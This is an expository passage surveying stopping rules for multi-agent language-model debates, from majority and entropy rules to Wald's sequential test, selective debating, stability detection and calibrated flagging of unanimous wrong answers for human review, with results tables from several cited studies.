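The simplest stopping rules use only the agents' answers. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compares several. An early-majority rule ends the debate after the first round in which more than half of the agents give the same answer. A unanimity rule ends it only when all of them do. An entropy rule ends it when the spread of answers falls below a threshold that depends on the number of agents. With three agents on MMLU, a two-to-one split is still above the threshold, so the entropy rule also requires unanimity.

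On a yes-or-no question, three agents always produce a majority in the first round, so the early-majority rule always stops the debate before they read one another's messages. The result is a vote on their first answers.

### A sequential test of agreement

In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Andrea Morandi adapts a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed for choosing between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. After each round, a judge model reads the agents' latest answers and scores their agreement from 0 to 1. The program compares how likely that score s is in a debate that is ready to stop, f₁(s), and in one that is not, f₀(s). It adds up the logarithms of these ratios over the rounds:

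Λ = Σᵣ log(f₁(sᵣ) / f₀(sᵣ)).

A high score raises the total and a low one reduces it. The program stops and returns the agents' answer once

Λ ≥ log((1 − β) / α),

and it stops and reports that the agents are not converging once

Λ ≤ log(β / (1 − α)).

Here α is the accepted risk of stopping a debate that isn't ready, and β is the risk of giving up on one that is ready. If both are 5 percent, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94, which correspond to odds of 19 to 1 for and against. A debate that reaches neither threshold ends after eight rounds with the best answer available.

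The paper's worked example uses two beta distributions, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1. Scores average 0.67 in debates that are ready to stop and 0.37 in the others. The logarithm of the ratio is then

−0.58 + 2.5 log s − 3 log(1 − s).

A score of 0.85 gives 4.71, so the debate stops after one round. A score of 0.65 gives 1.50, but a second score of 0.65 brings the total to 2.99, just enough to stop. A first score of 0.20 gives −3.93, and the program reports no consensus.

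These error limits hold only if the scores in successive rounds are independent. In a real debate they aren't, because agents carry their answers over from one round to the next. In simulations with independent scores, both error rates stayed below 2 percent. With a correlation of 0.6 between successive rounds, they rose to 6.5 and 7.2 percent, above the 5 percent target.

### Four calls or thirty-two

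Morandi chose the distributions in the example for a simulation. For a test on real debates, he fitted new ones to 40 questions per benchmark with known answers, using debates that ended right for f₁ and debates that ended wrong for f₀. The agents were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. Each method attempted the same 200 questions per benchmark:

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls | Time per question |
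|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vote on first answers | 99.0% | 1 | 3 | 10.0 s |
| GSM8K | Five-round debate | 99.0% | 5 | 15 | 42.2 s |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 | 12.1 s |
| MMLU | Vote on first answers | 94.4% | 1 | 3 | 12.0 s |
| MMLU | Five-round debate | 93.8% | 5 | 15 | 52.5 s |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 | 116.1 s |

On GSM8K, the sequential test used about a quarter of the calls and time of the five-round debate. Its accuracy was two points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. One question was how many children are in a park with 6 girls and twice as many boys. All three agents answered 18, the judge scored their agreement at 1.00, and the total jumped to 266.7. The program stopped after four calls and 7.5 seconds.

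This was typical, as 98 percent of the GSM8K debates ended after the first round. Each of these used three agent calls and one judge call, and the agents exchanged no messages. The sequential test had in effect replaced the debate with a vote and a judge, and the plain vote used slightly less compute and was at least as accurate.

On MMLU, 99.5 percent of the debates ran to the limit of eight rounds and took more than twice as long as the fixed debate. The agents agreed almost every time, whether or not they were right. In the calibration debates, the judge's scores averaged 0.95 when the final answer was wrong and 0.93 when it was right. With the fitted distributions, a score of 0.95 changes the total by only about −0.3, so reaching a threshold would take more than ten such rounds.

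Morandi thinks this result correctly shows that agreement carries no information. But the program then continues the debate, which is the most expensive choice. The calibration is more useful as a warning beforehand, because an operator who saw two nearly identical distributions could switch the test off and take a vote.

That warning is based on very few wrong answers. At the accuracies in the table, 40 questions would produce two or three wrong answers on MMLU and, on average, fewer than one on GSM8K. Each debate supplies several scores, but they resemble one another. Reliably estimating how the judge scores wrong answers would require a much larger or harder sample.

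### Debating only when one agent is unsure

A program can also decide before the first exchange whether to debate at all. Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, let a single agent answer first. They measured its confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If the confidence exceeded a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, they accepted the answer. Otherwise two more agents answered, and all three revised after reading the others' answers and confidence scores. These are the results on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries:

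| Model | Single answer | Debate on every question (6 calls) | Selective debate | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 44.6% | 45.5% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.1% | 48.5% | 53.7% | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 1.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.3% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% | 1.28 |

A question takes one call if the agents skip the debate and six if they hold a full one, so the debate rate can be calculated from the average number of calls. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.02 calls, which means the agents debated about 0.4 percent of the questions, or three out of 756. Yet selective debate scored 1.5 points higher than a single answer, a gain of 11 questions. Three debates can't have corrected 11 answers, so something else, such as a difference in prompts, must account for most of that gain.

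The full debates may also have been weaker than usual. Eo and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes copies of one model give nearly identical first answers and leaves them little to debate. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated intermediate steps, selective debate scored higher than full debate for three of the five models and 2.2 and 2.6 points lower for the other two.

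The method saves calls, but it is less clear whether it picks the right questions to debate, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

### Safe questions and useful questions

Hu and colleagues looked for the right questions by drawing three independent answers and checking how far they agreed. They then compared the vote with a separate debate on the same question. For Llama 3.1 8B on 300 MuSiQue questions, the counts were:

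| Three answers | Questions | Vote right | Vote wrong, debate right | Vote right, debate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

Debate helped only where all three answers differed, with 16 gains and two losses. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe but not where it is useful.

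Of the questions the vote got wrong, debate got 28, 25 and 26 percent right in the three groups, so disagreement seems to have made hardly any difference to its chance of helping. The counts suggest that losses were rare in the last group mainly because the vote was seldom right there. With Ministral 3 8B, debate overturned nine of the 18 correct votes in that group, a higher share than in the other two. Some of the gains and losses are also due to chance, since each debate started from newly written answers.

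Debating only when all three answers differ scored 45.0 percent with Llama, compared with 43.7 percent for debating every question and 40.3 percent for always voting. With Ministral, it scored 50.7 percent, compared with 49.0 percent for always voting, the better of the two fixed methods. Neither gain over the better fixed method was statistically significant. With Llama, debating selectively needs about 4.7 requests per question, compared with seven for debating every question.

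Choosing perfectly between vote and debate would have reached 56 percent with Llama and 58 percent with Ministral. Most of the missed opportunities were questions on which at least two answers matched, as they did on 31 of the 47 questions that only debate got right. The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but only 17 were. More elaborate controllers, which also used the length of the question and its passages, did no better than the simple rule.

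Hu and colleagues also tried to expose shared mistakes by challenging Llama's answers to the 127 unanimous questions. They showed the model each answer, asked for one reason the answer might be wrong, and let the model keep or change it. Llama chose to change all 127, including the 66 that were right. The model may change its answer whenever it is challenged, or the wording of the request may have pushed it towards "change". Either way, its replies couldn't be used to decide which questions to debate.

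### From a pair to a larger panel

Two different models are less likely than two copies to agree on a mistake, so their agreement is a better reason to stop. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a three-stage procedure with Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. If the two models' first answers match, the program accepts them. If not, the models debate until they agree or reach the round limit. The program also ends the debate if they swap answers twice in a row or both repeat their answers twice without agreeing. Additional agents then vote on unresolved questions, some after reading a summary of the debate and others starting afresh.

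On MMLU, the three stages divided the questions as follows:

| Where the question ended | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers matched | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Pair agreed after debate | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Larger vote | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |
| All questions | 100% | 86.3% | 1,977 |

Quick agreement was much more reliable than agreement after a debate, though the questions were also easier. But the two agents agreed at once on so many questions that their wrong answers in this group still account for nearly half of the procedure's errors. On 6.3 percent of all questions, the agents immediately agreed on a wrong answer and never discussed it.

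When Liu and colleagues made the pair debate even after their answers matched, accuracy on MMLU rose only from 86.30 to 86.36 percent, while token use doubled. This fits the scouting study, where debate after unanimous votes lost about as many right answers as it gained.

Using two different models mattered more. With copies of one model, accuracy fell to 82.8 percent on MMLU and from 54.0 to 48.0 percent on GPQA Diamond. The debate stage helped on MMLU, where accuracy dropped to 83.6 percent without it, when disputed questions went straight to the larger vote. On GPQA Diamond, skipping the debate scored half a point higher, a difference of one question. The main comparison includes votes among samples from each model alone but no vote that combines samples from both, so it can't show how much of the procedure's lead comes from debating.

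The pruning method of Ye and colleagues also limits whom an agent consults, but it selects messages within a debate rather than questions.

### Stopping when results settle

A program can end a debate when further rounds stop changing the results, even if the agents still disagree. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied this to panels of seven copies of a model that judged answers or solved reasoning tasks. After each round, the researchers counted how many of the seven were right on each question and fitted a smooth distribution to the counts. They then measured the largest gap between the cumulative curves of that round and the one before. The debate stopped once the gap had stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

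The debates ended after two to eight rounds instead of ten, and accuracy was at most 1.03 points lower than after all ten. Counting how many judges are right requires knowing the right answers, so the method can find a suitable number of rounds on a labelled sample but can't determine when to stop on a new question.

A debate can also settle on wrong answers. By the third set of answers, most panels had moved towards all seven agents being right or all seven being wrong. On BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, a majority vote among Llama 3.1 8B agents scored 81.8 percent, while the debate settled after seven rounds at 73.7 percent. The stopping rule had ended the debate close to its final accuracy, but that accuracy was lower than the vote's.

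A system that decides when to stop a debate must also choose which answer to return. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to do both for debates among Llama 3.1 8B agents. The complete system averaged 57.3 percent over five tests. When the model only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, the average was 52.3 percent, slightly below the 52.7 percent for an untrained moderator doing both.

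### Unanimous and wrong

A rule that ends a debate when the models agree will also end it when they agree on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which debated MMLU-Pro questions from eight subjects for four rounds. The models' first answers differed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and 469 of those debates (23.9 percent) ended with all three giving the same wrong answer. The share ranged from 12.1 percent in mathematics to 34.8 percent in law.

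Another 117 questions, or 5.3 percent of those without an initial dispute, ended with all the models giving a wrong answer. Agreement before discussion was therefore a much better sign of a correct answer than agreement reached through it, partly because undisputed questions are easier. A program can easily record when the agents agreed, but a rule that checks only whether they agree now doesn't use that information.

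### What calibration can detect

Wang and colleagues tried to catch cases where the agents agreed on a wrong answer by using the agents' stated confidence. Each agent gave a probability for every option, and the program averaged them. Using the known answers to half of the questions, they set a cutoff low enough that the right answer's average probability reached it about 95 percent of the time. For a new question, the program keeps every option at or above the cutoff. If only one remains, the program returns it. Otherwise, it passes the question to a person.

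The cutoff depends on how trustworthy the agents' confidence is in each subject. After the last round, it was 0.5 percent in engineering and 26 percent in mathematics. If the agents give option C an average of 97 percent and option D 2 percent, both options are above the engineering cutoff, so a person has to decide. Only C is above the mathematics cutoff, so the program answers.

Across all subjects, this flagged 81.9 percent of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9 percent of the unanimous right ones. The error rate is 14.6 percent among all unanimous answers and 4.3 percent among those not flagged, but 39 percent of unanimous answers have to go to a person. A much simpler rule, which flags any question whose top option averages below 95 percent, flagged 79.4 percent of the wrong answers and 26.8 percent of the right ones.

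Results in law and mathematics were far from the averages, at opposite extremes. In law, the method flagged 97.5 percent of the wrong agreements and 95.9 percent of the right ones, so it sent almost everything to a person. In mathematics, it flagged only four of the 35 wrong agreements. The agents' top answer was already right about 95 percent of the time, so a 95 percent target let nearly all the remaining mistakes pass. A stricter target would catch more of them but also flag more right answers.

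The calibration guarantees that the options kept include the right answer about 95 percent of the time, averaged over all questions, so when only one option is kept, it may be right less often. The guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance, not when the program checks after every round and stops as soon as one option remains. Answers returned that way before the last round were still 90.0 to 96.8 percent accurate, depending on the subject. New questions must also resemble the calibration questions, so a cutoff set on one year's exam may fail on the next.
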